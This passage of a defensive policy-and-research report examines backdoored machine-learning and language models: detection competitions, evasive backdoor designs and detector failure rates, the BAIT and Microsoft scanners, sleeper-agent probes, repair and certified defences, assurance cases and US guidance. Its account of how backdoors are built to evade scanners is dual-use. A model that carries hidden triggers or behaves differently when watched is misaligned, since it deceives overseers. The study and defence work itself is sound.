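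The upper bound implies that an attacker can make a backdoor harder to detect by narrowing it, for example to tanks seen from above, because this lowers P. A trigger that must match exactly has a similar effect, since fewer inputs activate it. The lower bound decreases as Δ decreases, so the defender is guaranteed a smaller difference to find when a backdoor changes the answer only occasionally.

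Practical scanners have the same difficulty. The ODSCAN paper reports that patches which fool clean object detectors can succeed more than 50% of the time, while its reconstructions of real triggers often succeeded only 50% to 70% of the time. A planted backdoor with a low success rate would therefore be hard to tell from a natural weakness. Fine-tuning on clean data can weaken a backdoor without removing it, as it did in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents, and a scanner that looks for reliable triggers could easily miss it. An agency that fine-tunes a model before scanning it may therefore make a surviving backdoor harder to find, which is a reason to scan both before and after.

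### Backdoors built to evade detection

Most of TrojAI's test backdoors were not designed to defeat a particular detector. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition that did test backdoors designed to evade detection. It had tracks for detecting backdoors, identifying which answer a backdoor produced, locating the trigger, and building evasive backdoors. In a final round, participants tried to detect backdoors made with one of the best evasion methods.

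To make detection hard, the competition's organisers fine-tuned clean image classifiers to add a backdoor while penalising differences from the clean ones, and they trained the models to react only to the exact trigger. Three well-known detectors scored AUCs of only 0.63 to 0.74 on these models, while the winning participants reached 0.9998. The winners also identified the attacker's chosen answer in 98.6% of models, compared with 55.7% for the best of the older methods.

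Locating the trigger was much harder. The organisers measured how much the predicted and true trigger positions overlapped, as a share of the total area they covered. The best participant scored 28.4%, and the older methods scored at most 6.6%.

In the evasion track, each participant submitted 200 backdoored classifiers of handwritten digits, and each backdoor had to work on more than 97% of triggered images. Participants knew which three detectors they had to beat, and they tried to minimise the highest AUC that any detector achieved. The organisers trained one of the detectors, MNTD, on some of the submitted models and tested it on the rest. The highest AUC was 0.94 for ordinary backdoors, 0.74 for the organisers' own evasive ones, and between 0.49 and 0.54 for the three winners, which is about the level of guessing.

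For the final round, the organisers trained 1,000 digit classifiers, half of them with backdoors made by the second-placed method. The older detectors again did little better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.49 to 0.60. But two participants built new detectors that achieved 1.00, one of which was a classifier that worked directly on the weights. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that evading existing detectors doesn't guarantee evading future ones, and that it may be difficult to plant a backdoor without leaving a mark on the weights.

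This is good news for defenders, but it depends on the detectors' designers acting last. In the final round, they knew they were facing a new evasion method and had time to respond. A classifier that works on weights also has to learn from labelled examples, and an agency has none for an enemy's secret method. The models were small, and the winners mostly used different detectors for different datasets. The competition shows that evasive backdoors can be detected in principle, but a buyer using a scanner published last year is relying on the equivalent of the older detectors.

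A TrojAI team designed GRASP, which strengthens a backdoor attack by making the model's answer change less abruptly near triggered inputs. This makes the trigger harder to find by gradient descent, and GRASP evaded detectors that rely on that method while keeping the backdoor effective. The attacks on compiled and pre-trained models by Chen and colleagues and by Choudhary and colleagues also defeated most of the published detectors tested against them.

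### Language models

TrojAI's three language-model sets contain just 194 models, 1% of the total, and only two of the sets were for detection. In the first detection set, the best detectors all ranked every model correctly, but the secret test had only 12 models. If six were clean and a detector flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence, because 1 − 0.05^(1/6) is about 0.39.

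The backdoors in that round were also easy to find. The testers had trained each model to give a fixed response to a fixed phrase, and the models had memorised both so thoroughly that they would complete the trigger from its first word. The testers trained later models in a subtler behaviour, which was to answer the question correctly and then advertise an invented product in different words each time. Reese and colleagues list the results of trigger inversion and related methods for 17 rounds, none of which is a later language-model round.

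BAIT, the Purdue team's winning detector, looks for the memorised response rather than the trigger. Suppose the planted response is "Oranges ripen slowly in winter". Training on this sentence repeatedly makes each word a strong predictor of the next, even without the trigger. BAIT takes ordinary prompts, tries each word fragment in the vocabulary as the start of an answer, and observes what the model writes next. After "Oranges", a clean model's next words depend on the prompt, but the backdoored model continues with "ripen slowly in winter" almost regardless of the prompt. BAIT computes a score from the probabilities of these next words and flags the model if the score exceeds 0.9.

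The Purdue team tested BAIT on 125 language models, about half of which had a backdoor. Three were OpenAI models that the team could only query and fine-tune through OpenAI's service. BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five methods adapted from elsewhere. It also scored 1.00 on its first attempt at a revised version of the TrojAI round, without any tuning, so it was not simply fitted to one test. The backdoors used two known designs, neither made to defeat BAIT, and all had fixed responses of 5 to 20 words. BAIT would probably do much worse against a model that writes insecure code or a varied advertisement, because there is no fixed response to find.

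Microsoft's scanner, described in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, also relies on memorisation. It prompts a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, which often include poisoned examples. It then searches these fragments for strings that draw an unusual amount of the model's attention and make its output much more predictable. It ranks these strings as candidate triggers, and the analyst doesn't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour beforehand. Microsoft reports a low false-positive rate on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It also says that the scanner needs access to the weights and works best on backdoors that produce a predictable response, which is BAIT's main weakness too.

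In 2024, Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* tested probes on the backdoored models from the *Sleeper Agents* experiment. A probe is a simple classifier that takes as input the numbers inside a network while it processes text. The researchers built theirs from a few pairs of contrasting statements, such as the model answering yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous, and used no knowledge of the triggers. The probes predicted whether a model was about to misbehave with an AUC above 0.99.

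The probe works remarkably well for such a simple tool, but it doesn't help certify a model. It responds to the model's internal state once the trigger is in the input, so it could raise an alarm while the model is in use but can't reveal a dormant backdoor during testing. Nobody had trained these models to evade a probe, and the researchers caution that deliberately planted backdoors may be easier to detect than misbehaviour that arises naturally.

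Reese and colleagues conclude that language models are a security crisis, and that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. That seems too strong for backdoors with fixed responses, given how well BAIT did. It is more convincing for backdoors that are triggered by a topic or the course of a conversation and behave differently each time, because they give a scanner no memorised string to find.

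### What a clean scan is worth

About half the models in TrojAI's test sets had backdoors, but an agency would hope that far fewer of the models it considers do. When backdoors are rarer, a flagged model is less likely to have one. Suppose that 1% of models have a backdoor, and that a scanner flags 90% of the backdoored models and 10% of the clean ones. The scanner's rates are close to those of the detector for the Lazarus attack. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 models.

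| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 backdoored models | 9 | 1 |
| 990 clean models | 99 | 891 |

Only 9 of the 108 flagged models have a backdoor, so an alarm raises the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 8%. In a test set where half the models were backdoored, 90% of the same scanner's alarms would be correct. An agency that rejected every flagged model would reject 11 clean models for each backdoored one, so it needs a second, slower check for flagged models.

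Of the 892 models that passed, one has a backdoor, so a clean scan lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.1%. That reduction is worthwhile, but it depends on the 90% detection rate, which was measured on known kinds of backdoor.

Now suppose that the attackers knew the scanner and built their backdoors so that it flags backdoored models no more often than clean ones. On average, it flags one of the 10 backdoored models and passes nine. Of the 900 models that pass, nine have a backdoor, which is 1%, the same probability as before the scan.

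The general rule is

odds after a clean scan = odds before × (1 − d)/(1 − a),

where d is the detection rate and a is the false-alarm rate. For the ordinary backdoors, the fraction is 0.1/0.9, so a clean scan divides the odds by nine. For the evasive ones, d equals a, the fraction is 1, and the scan provides no information. If half of the attackers evade the scanner, d is 50%, and a clean scan lowers the probability only to about 0.6%.

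A second scanner helps if it makes different mistakes. If two scanners had the same rates and independent errors, clean results from both would divide the odds of a backdoor by 81. But BAIT and Microsoft's scanner both depend on memorisation, so a backdoor that escapes one is more likely to escape the other. Weight analysis and trigger inversion would probably be a better pair, at least for models small enough for weight analysis to work.

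An agency can't measure d for a backdoor it has never seen, and a competent attacker can download published scanners and adjust a model until it passes them. The agency could make this harder by keeping some of its detectors secret, as NIST did with its test models. The attacker would then have to deliver the model without knowing whether it would pass.

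## Can a backdoor be neutralised without being found?

An agency that can't rely on a clean scan could try to neutralise a possible backdoor in every model it buys. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, an analogy they credit to the cryptographer Or Zamir. Soap removes germs that nobody has seen, and it does no harm if there were none. The proofs that some backdoors are undetectable don't rule out this approach, because it doesn't require telling clean models from backdoored ones. The difficulty is disabling any backdoor without damaging the skills the agency bought the model for.

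### Asking the model about other inputs

The method of Goldwasser and colleagues comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program that adds numbers modulo n (it keeps only the remainder after division by n) is wrong on a random 15% of inputs, and a user needs x + y. The program may be wrong on that sum, so the user draws a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results. The u cancels, so the final result is x + y if all three answers are right, which happens about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this with new values of u and takes the most common result, an error becomes very unlikely, even though the user never learns which inputs are faulty.

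A backdoored model is also right on average and wrong on certain inputs, except that an attacker chose them. Suppose a model estimates a vehicle's fuel consumption from n sensor readings, and the true relationship is linear. The attacker has corrupted the answer for one set of readings, x*, and for everything close to it. The buyer proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a random point x from the whole range of possible readings.
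2. Draw a second point x′ on the straight line through x* and x, using a rule that makes x′, taken by itself, uniformly random too.
3. Ask the model for its answers at x and x′.
4. Extend the line through these two answers to get the value at x*.
5. Repeat, and take the median of the results.

The model almost never receives an input from the corrupted region. Randomised smoothing, an older technique, averages a model's outputs over slightly altered copies of the input. It protects against many adversarial examples, but an attacker can defeat it by corrupting the model's outputs on all inputs near x*.

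The rule in the second step matters. In a ball with n dimensions, only a share 2⁻ⁿ of the volume lies within half the radius. If x* were the centre and the buyer drew x′ evenly along the line, half of the draws would land in that small region, and an attacker could corrupt all of it without hurting the model's average accuracy.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, whatever the attacker did, the result at every x* is within δ of the value of one fixed clean function, except with negligible probability. The buyer needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to n. The model only has to be accurate on average, which the buyer can check. The main assumption is that the true answers are close to linear for inputs spread evenly over a known region.

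The method loses precision because x and x′ usually lie close together and far from x*, so extending the line magnifies small errors. To guarantee a result within δ, the model must be within δ/(20n) of the truth on most inputs. For a photograph with 150,528 numbers, that is about a three-millionth of δ. If the noise in the true answers is harmless and the buyer has some labelled data, the magnification falls from roughly n to n^0.9, which is still about 46,000 for the photograph. For curved relationships described by polynomials of degree d, the buyer needs d + 1 points on the line, and the magnification is around (nd²)^d. At degree 2, that is hundreds of billions for a photograph.

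Goldwasser and colleagues can also produce a whole clean model when the inputs and the answer are all yes-or-no values. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends only on whether an odd number of inputs in a certain group are "yes". If every weight in the true function is either zero or at least τ in size, any model close enough to that function has sizeable weights on the same parities, whatever else the attacker did. The buyer finds these parities by querying the model, estimates their weights from trusted data, and uses the resulting sum in place of the original model, so nothing the attacker chose remains.

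This covers shallow decision trees, which experts believe nobody can learn efficiently from random examples alone. So a buyer can get something from an untrustworthy model that they couldn't get from trusted data. But with 1,000 input variables and trees about ten levels deep, the model may be wrong on at most one input in 36 million.

The vehicle classifier is unlike any of these cases. Nobody knows a simple formula that links pixels to vehicle types, and real photographs are a tiny, uneven part of all possible combinations of pixel values. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that when the true function has no structure to exploit, a treatment that only queries the model needs about as many examples and queries as the number of examples needed to learn the task from scratch. They leave open whether a defender who uses the weights could do better.

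### Outvoting the poison

Certified defences against poisoning that combine the votes of models trained on separate parts of the data make no assumption about the form of the true function. The standard example is Deep Partition Aggregation, which Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published in 2021. It assigns each training example to a part using a hash of that example's content alone, so a poisoned example changes only one part and can corrupt at most one vote.

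At worst, a corrupted vote moves from the winning answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, fewer than (n₁ − n₂)/2 poisoned examples cannot have changed the result.

Suppose the vendor of the vehicle classifier splits its 400,000 photographs into 800 parts of about 500 and trains one model on each. When the models are shown a marked tank, 620 vote "tank", 90 vote "civilian car" and 90 vote for something else. Each poisoned photograph can change only one model's vote, which narrows the 530-vote lead by at most two. Up to 264 poisoned photographs therefore cannot have changed the answer, whatever the trigger looks like and even if every label is correct. If a subcontractor had slipped in 300, the guarantee would no longer hold, although the answer would probably still be right. To change it, at least 265 of the photographs would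 have to fall into different parts, and each would have to corrupt its model on its own.

The system can compute this margin for every photograph it receives and refer close votes to a person. This is an advantage over a test report, which covers only the photographs the testers had.

But each model learns from 500 photographs instead of 400,000. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small photographs for training and 10,000 for testing, Levine and Feizi used 50 parts and reached about 70% accuracy, compared with over 90% for ordinary training. They could certify half of the test images against nine added training images. On handwritten digits, a much easier task, they could certify half against more than 500. Later refinements such as Finite Aggregation (2022) raised the certified share by a few percentage points on similarly small collections.

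The numbers are worse for language models. In one case, 250 documents were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor. Outvoting them takes a gap of more than 500 votes, which requires at least 501 models even if they all agree. Splitting a corpus of 260 billion tokens 501 ways leaves about 519 million tokens for each model. At the usual 20 tokens per weight, that supports models with 26 million weights instead of one with 13 billion. The total computation needn't rise, since the small models together have as many weights as the large one, but each would write poorly. The models would also have to vote on every token, and the guarantee would cover an answer only if every vote had a large enough margin.

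In 2022 Wang, Levine and Feizi conjectured that if the best possible learner needs n clean examples to get an answer right, a training set of N examples can withstand roughly N/n poisoned ones. If so, tolerance for poison should grow with the corpus, but Souly and colleagues found that under ordinary training it hardly does. The near-constant number of poisoned examples needed for an attack may therefore be due more to ordinary training than to a limit in the data, in which case a better training method might tolerate more poison.

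### Repairing finished models in TrojAI

TrojAI's second phase included rounds in which teams had to repair models. NIST gave each team's program a model without disclosing whether it had a backdoor, sometimes along with a few examples. The program returned a repaired model, which could include an input filter, and NIST scored it by

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after)/(ASR before) × (accuracy after)/(accuracy before),

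where ASR is the attack success rate. If a repair cuts the ASR from 95% to 19% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For clean models the first factor is 1, so only the loss of accuracy counts.

Reese and colleagues compare three methods in the June 2024 image round:

| Method | ASR after repair | Accuracy of backdoored models | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
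| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting internal values | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 |

(They also print 0.97 for the last method, but the other columns imply 0.94.)

These scores are consistent with a simple average over equal numbers of backdoored and clean models. If so, a program that returned every model unchanged would score 0.5. Pruning scores only slightly higher and ruins the clean models, which is a serious problem for an agency that plans to treat every model it buys.

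The two better methods came from SRI. They use a separate network to compare the model's internal values for a new picture with those for 300 clean reference pictures, then either reject the picture or substitute corrected values. SRI trained this network on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, with up to 20 poisoned examples for each, so it learned from the kinds of trigger that TrojAI used. An agency has no such examples of an enemy's method. Performance also depended on the reference pictures. In a separate experiment, the remaining ASR was about 18% with pictures from the same source and 29% with pictures from elsewhere.

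Other teams' methods need no poisoned examples. A Boston University team blurred each picture to wipe out small, sharp triggers, but blurring would do little against a large painted mark. SEAM, from Peraton and Indiana University, trains the model on clean examples with random labels until it has forgotten both its task and any backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a small, correctly labelled set. A method from the University of California San Diego overwrites the last layer with a fixed symmetrical pattern and retrains the other layers on a little clean data, which need not come from the original training set. The evidence for all these methods is experimental, and Reese and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt can easily break defences built on such rules of thumb.

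Language models proved much harder to repair than image models. The scoring was the same, except that MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, replaced accuracy. The best of seven entries had a fidelity of 0.52, and an entry labelled "trojai-example", presumably the organisers' sample program, had 0.45. If the mix of models was similar to that in the image round, the winner scored little better than if it had left the models unchanged.

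### Newer methods for language models

More recent results look better. The Russian security news site SecurityLab (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, describes three new methods.

One method applies to the adapters that developers train on top of a fixed model. It looks for the directions in an adapter along which a backdoor acts and removes them without retraining. The attack success rate fell from almost 100% to below 10%, and the models kept the skills they had gained from the adapter.

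Another defence lets the model learn the backdoor but confines it to one part of the model. The developer adds several specialised blocks before fine-tuning, steers the malicious behaviour into one of them, then switches that block off by setting a single number to zero. In tests on four model families and three kinds of attack, this usually cut the attack success rate from almost 100% to between 0% and 10%. The method protects developers whose fine-tuning data may be poisoned, but it can't help a buyer whose model already contains a backdoor when it arrives.

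The remaining method best fits an agency's situation because it requires neither a clean copy of the model nor any knowledge of the backdoor. The defender makes several copies of the suspect model, plants a different backdoor in each, and looks for internal components that all of these backdoors change. The defender then suppresses those components and briefly fine-tunes the model to restore its quality. This worked against backdoors that altered answers, refused legitimate requests or added dangerous code. The method relies on the unknown backdoor using the same components as the planted ones, and an attacker who knows the method has a reason to avoid those components.

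These figures come from a press summary of tests on attacks that the researchers chose. Even at face value, a remaining success rate of 10% is high if the attacker can keep trying.

### Gone or only masked

A low attack success rate straight after a repair doesn't show that the backdoor has gone. In the *Sleeper Agents* replication, for example, pirate training suppressed a backdoor that later came back.

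A better standard is the definition Goldwasser and colleagues use in their proofs, under which a treated model should come out essentially the same whether or not the original had a backdoor. A vendor can test for this by planting a harmless backdoor in one copy of a model, applying the repair to that copy and to a clean one, and comparing the results. The vendor should then put both copies through whatever the buyer will do next, such as fine-tuning and conversion to fewer bits, and check after each step whether the trigger works again.

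Researchers could also poison the repaired and clean models with a few examples of the backdoor. If the repaired model relearns it from 10 examples and the clean one needs 100, some trace of the backdoor survived the repair. These tests can't be run on an attacker's unknown backdoor, so the results apply there only to the extent that the planted backdoors resemble it.

Masking may still be enough in some systems. SRI's filter and the question-asking method of Goldwasser and colleagues both leave the suspect weights in place and control the output. The question-asking method has a guarantee that covers every input, so the buyer doesn't need to know what the weights contain. A filter without such a guarantee can be trusted only as far as it has been tested, and it doesn't protect anyone who copies the weights and runs them without it.

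### Retraining from trusted data

An agency can also discard the weights and train a new model with its own code, random numbers and equipment. Whatever the new model learns then comes from the data, so the assurance is as good as the agency's knowledge of that data. Natural trojans may reappear, because they come from data that nobody has poisoned.

This is feasible for the vehicle classifier. Checking 400,000 labels at five seconds each would take one person about 14 weeks. That would catch false labels but probably miss clean-label poisoning. The agency could reduce this risk by taking some of the photographs itself, or by using the provenance record to train a separate model on each supplier's photographs and having the models vote. If nine suppliers each delivered enough photographs to train a model, one dishonest supplier would control only one of the nine votes, however many pictures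 it had poisoned, and could not change any answer that won by at least three votes.

If labels are scarce, the agency could have the suspect model label trusted photographs and train a new network on those labels. A trigger that never appears in the photographs can't affect the labels. The new network should start from fresh random weights, since subliminal learning can pass on hidden traits between models that start from the same weights. Nobody has proved that this removes every backdoor, but it takes little compute for a small classifier.

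Large language models are different, because fine-tuning a public model builds on its earlier training and few buyers could pay for pretraining. Checking the training data would be harder than paying for the training. A model with 600 million weights needs about 12 billion tokens, or some 9 billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute would take about 300 working years to read them once, and the model would be far weaker than those that contractors already offer.

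## What can an accrediting official still claim about a model?

Few agencies can retrain a large language model, so the authorizing official (formerly called the accrediting official) usually has to decide about weights that somebody else produced. No available evidence would let that official certify that the model has no backdoor. But an authority to operate is a decision to accept risk, so the official has to say which risks remain and on what terms the agency may use the system.

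### An assurance case for the vehicle classifier

An assurance case lists each claim about a system with the evidence for it. Suppose the agency has bought the vehicle classifier in its most defensible form. The vendor trained nine models, each on photographs from a different supplier, and the models vote. The agency chose the random seed, an independent laboratory repeated the training, and testers worked with the converted version that runs on the agency's drones.

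| Claim | Evidence | What it excludes | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drones run the version that the agency tested | Hashes and signatures of the converted files match every night | Swaps and edits after signing | Anything in the models at signing |
| The declared photographs and code produced the models | The laboratory repeated the training and got identical weights | Undeclared data or code, edits before signing, random numbers chosen by the vendor | Poisoned photographs; approved code with a hostile effect |
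| The classifier rarely takes an ordinary military vehicle for a civilian car | No such error on 10,000 new photographs of military vehicles | An error rate above about 0.03% on similar photographs, with 95% confidence | Vehicles that carry a trigger |
| The models have no backdoor of a familiar kind | Weight analysis and trigger inversion found nothing | Most backdoors like those the scanners' designers tested | New kinds, and backdoors built to pass |
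| One supplier can't change a clear verdict | The vote of nine separately trained models | One dishonest supplier, if the winning answer leads by at least three votes | Suppliers with a common source; weaknesses that all nine models share |
| A false "tank" label can't cause an attack by itself | Operators compare each one with a thermal image | Attacks on civilians because of the label alone | Tanks labelled "civilian car", which nobody checks |
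| The agency can withdraw the classifier in four hours | A timed drill | Further harm after someone discovers the problem | Harm before then |

The claim about scans is the weakest. Reese and colleagues describe a late TrojAI experiment testing detectors on backdoors that fire less reliably than those in the official rounds. On question-answering models, the median detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05. But on 12 language models, the four detectors that had ranked every model correctly in the official round varied widely, and at worst did little better than guessing. Although 12 models are a small sample, the result matters because an attacker with many chances to use a trigger may accept an unreliable one.

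Reese and colleagues also list larger frontier models, reasoning models and AI agents among the areas that TrojAI's evaluations omitted or only partly covered. An official who has to authorise one of these should leave that line of the table nearly empty rather than fill it with TrojAI's scores for image classifiers.

The last two claims differ from the others because they concern the system around the model, and they hold whatever the model has learned.

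### Wording that overclaims

The same evidence could lead to this authorisation:

> The vendor has established the model's provenance and integrity, and security scans confirm that it contains no backdoor. We approve it for target identification.

The statement about provenance is true. The one about scans turns a search that found nothing into proof that there was nothing to find, and the approval covers any way of using the labels. A version that keeps to the evidence is longer:

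> The drones run the files that we tested. The classifier labelled none of 10,000 new photographs of military vehicles "civilian car". Two scanners found no backdoor of the kinds they can detect. This evidence does not rule out a backdoor with an unknown trigger. Analysts may use the classifier to decide which pictures to look at first. Nobody may ignore a vehicle because the classifier labelled it "civilian car". This approval ends after twelve months, or earlier if anyone changes the weights, the conversion tool or the classifier's use.

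The restriction on "civilian car" matters most, because that is the answer an enemy would want to plant. The expiry clause is there because the test result holds only for the converted files and the kind of photographs the testers used.

An official also has no basis for the weaker claim that "the risk of a backdoor is low." A clean scan lowers the odds by some factor, but nobody knows what the odds were before the scan. The official can still report the scan and its known detection rate.

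### Limiting the harm

The agency can protect itself against a backdoor without finding it by restricting what a compromised model could do. Each of the usual measures stops only some attackers.

A backdoor can only use the access that its model has. The poisoned agents in the experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues were dangerous because an agent may be able to read credentials or download a program. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, published ten practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they include giving an agent only the permissions its task needs and restricting its network connections to approved addresses. These limits stop an attacker who wants the model to do something unusual, such as sending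 files abroad. They don't help the vehicle classifier, because the enemy only wants a false label and the classifier must be allowed to return labels.

The attacker also has to get the trigger to the model. If a model reads only an agency's own maintenance records, an outsider who poisoned its training data through a web page may have no way to activate the backdoor, although an insider still could. Restricting inputs does not help if the trigger occurs in them without any action by the attacker, as a date or ordinary text in a file path can. It also does not protect the vehicle classifier, because the enemy can drive a vehicle bearing the trigger past the camera.

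Independent checks on consequential outputs work against every kind of attacker if they cover the answer the attacker wants. Suppose a unit photographs 500 vehicles a day and the classifier labels 20 of them as military. Analysts who confirm those 20 will protect civilians from false alarms, but the marked tank is among the other 480. If they also check a random 5% of these, or 24 pictures, they have a 5% chance of catching any particular marked tank and a 64% chance of catching at least one of 20. The check should also use different evidence, such as a thermal image, which a painted mark probably won't change much. An analyst who sees only the label has nothing to check it against.

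The Department of Defense applies the same idea to software. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, an instruction in force since 8 September 2026 treats AI-written code as unverified input. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect security or safety. This review would catch crude malicious code from a backdoored coding model but could miss a subtle flaw.

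A second model from another vendor can check every picture. If only one of the two has a backdoor, they will disagree about the marked tank, and an analyst can look at the picture. This adds work because the models will also disagree over ordinary errors. If each is wrong on 5% of pictures, independently of the other, they will disagree on up to about 10%, or 49 pictures a day.

A second opinion from another vendor's model fails when the models share training data. Two vendors may have bought photographs from the same subcontractor or started from the same public model. Both classifiers would then call the marked tank a civilian car, and their agreement would make the wrong answer look confirmed. Before relying on a second opinion, the agency should compare the two provenance records for common suppliers and ancestors. Language models are a harder case because most learned from overlapping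 parts of the public web and their free-text answers are difficult to compare automatically.

Monitoring a deployed model works best against an attacker who needs to use the trigger many times. The unit can keep the pictures and later compare the model's labels with what the vehicles turned out to be. For language models, it can also use probes like those Anthropic built for its sleeper agents. Reese and colleagues trained such probes to recognise active backdoors in models from TrojAI's April 2024 round. The best probe for each backdoor had a median AUC of 0.993. The average was 0.998 for backdoors whose planted response came right after the trigger in training, but 0.865 where the response could appear anywhere after it, so detection depends partly on the attacker's design. Reese and colleagues also trained the probes on triggered examples, which an agency wouldn't have.

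ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarises other weaknesses found at a NIST workshop in May 2026. Ordinary monitoring of networks and logins may miss a change in a model's behaviour, and an investigator may be unable to reproduce a failure because the model can answer differently each time. An enemy who saves the trigger for one decisive day will have succeeded before monitoring helps.

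The last measure is a tested way to withdraw the model. It requires regular drills and a fallback, which for the vehicle classifier could be a larger team of analysts or an older model. An older model is a poor fallback if the vendor trained it on the same photographs. Drones without radio contact will keep using the classifier until they return. Agents are harder to withdraw. Participants in the NIST workshop pointed out that isolating one machine may not be enough when an agent has access to several services, so the operator must also be able to cancel its credentials. Contracts should provide for withdrawal. Guidance from the NSA and allied agencies, as reported in TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, suggests audit rights and continuity requirements.

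The October practices cover incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. The agencies count behaviour planted by an attacker as instructed, so a backdoor falls outside this definition. This could cause confusion during an emergency, because an operator who sees an agent copying files can't tell whether an attacker planted the behaviour. The agency's procedure should therefore be to stop the agent first and classify the incident afterwards.

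### What official guidance says

US guidance mostly treats a possible backdoor as a risk to manage. When NIST published its taxonomy of AI attacks in March 2025, co-author Apostol Vassilev told Nextgov (*NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks*, 2025) that there are theoretical limits on how strong current defences can be, so organisations need a "risk budget they are willing to live with" and a plan for recovering from a breach. SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* reports that NIST found no reliable benchmarks for judging defences, which makes such a budget hard to calculate.

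NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102, on 9 November 2026. The draft focuses on attacks against AI agents and covers ways of "mitigating and managing the consequences" of attacks. The public can comment until 18 December. NIST intends the document to provide a common vocabulary for later standards, so even the final version won't specify what evidence an official needs.

CISA, the NSA and partner agencies published guidance on AI data security in May 2025. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), poisoned data can spread from an early source, such as an expired web domain, through later training, and defence targeting is one of the fields where this is most dangerous. ExecutiveGov lists quality controls and provenance checks during data collection among the recommended steps. Both are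 sensible, but poisoned data with correct labels could pass them.

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, says in its *SAFE-AI Full Report* that it expects most organisations to acquire language models with "little or no method of determining the risks" of running them. It recommends controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue and discusses the risk that remains.

The Pentagon's guidance gives the authorizing official the most discretion. Version 2 of its *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) lets each part of the department set its own risk tolerance and adapt the controls to its mission. System owners must document every deviation so that the official can weigh it with the test results and the intended use. No one may use this flexibility to accept "unmanageable risks". If a deviation leaves a risk unmitigated, the owner must track and close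 it through a plan of action and milestones.

That last rule doesn't fit backdoors well, because nobody could show that the risk of an unknown trigger was closed. An official could use the plan for work that someone can finish, such as obtaining a missing supplier record or testing a withdrawal procedure. The remaining risk belongs in the authorisation itself, as an accepted risk with limits on use.

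Congress asked for more in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the annual defence policy law, which was enacted on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the department 180 days to adopt a security policy for AI that covers model tampering and supply-chain attacks, and until 31 August 2026 to report on its current practices. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) ordered a security framework for AI contractors that must address insiders, poisoned data and tampering. The department must keep the protections proportional to the risk and weigh them against the harm of slowing AI development. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI policy wins in the NDAA* describes section 1533, which creates a team to set mandatory requirements for assessing the department's models.

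Progress is hard to judge from outside. Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* notes that section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework itself, only for a status update by 16 June 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets*, published after that date, still treated the content of the framework as an open question. In August, the same paper's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the section 1512 report as still to come. It also noted that on 13 July the Pentagon had suspended the second phase of its cybersecurity certification programme for contractors, which Congress wanted the framework to build on.

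The department's general policy favours speed. Its AI strategy, as quoted in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, states that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A presidential memorandum of June 2026 has a different emphasis in one of its four pillars, assurance, which calls for systems that are reliable, controllable and protected from unauthorised interference (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*).

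TrojAI's recommendations go further than most of this guidance. Reese and colleagues want organisations to do a risk analysis and have an AI red team or certification body rigorously test models before deploying them in critical systems. They also recommend combining careful data sourcing, provenance checks, filters on a running model and continuous monitoring, because no single safeguard is enough. The testing body could certify which tests a model had passed, but not that the model had no backdoor.

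### Is a sound process enough?

The best argument for relying on process assurance is that it shortens the list of people who could have planted a backdoor. Suppose access logs show that only 14 of the vendor's employees could have changed the classifier's weights, code or random numbers. The agency can vet them, require two of them to approve each change and know whom to investigate if something goes wrong. The backdoors with the strongest proofs of undetectability all require this kind of access.

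A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would write part of this approach into law. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that contractors with AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their model weights and training, and report any sabotage. They would also have to confirm the information at least every 90 days and report national security incidents within 72 hours of discovery. The information would come from the contractor, so it would be little help if the contractor were hostile. A small firm that sells vehicle classifiers would probably fall below the threshold.

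The argument is much weaker for training data. The vehicle classifier's photographers and labellers might add another 60 names, and somebody could still check that list. For a language model trained on public web pages, the list includes everyone who can publish one. Reese and colleagues add that insiders remain a tangible risk because their legitimate access makes it easier to insert a trigger or poison a dataset. A short list therefore makes an attack less likely, but it doesn't show that nobody on it carried one out.

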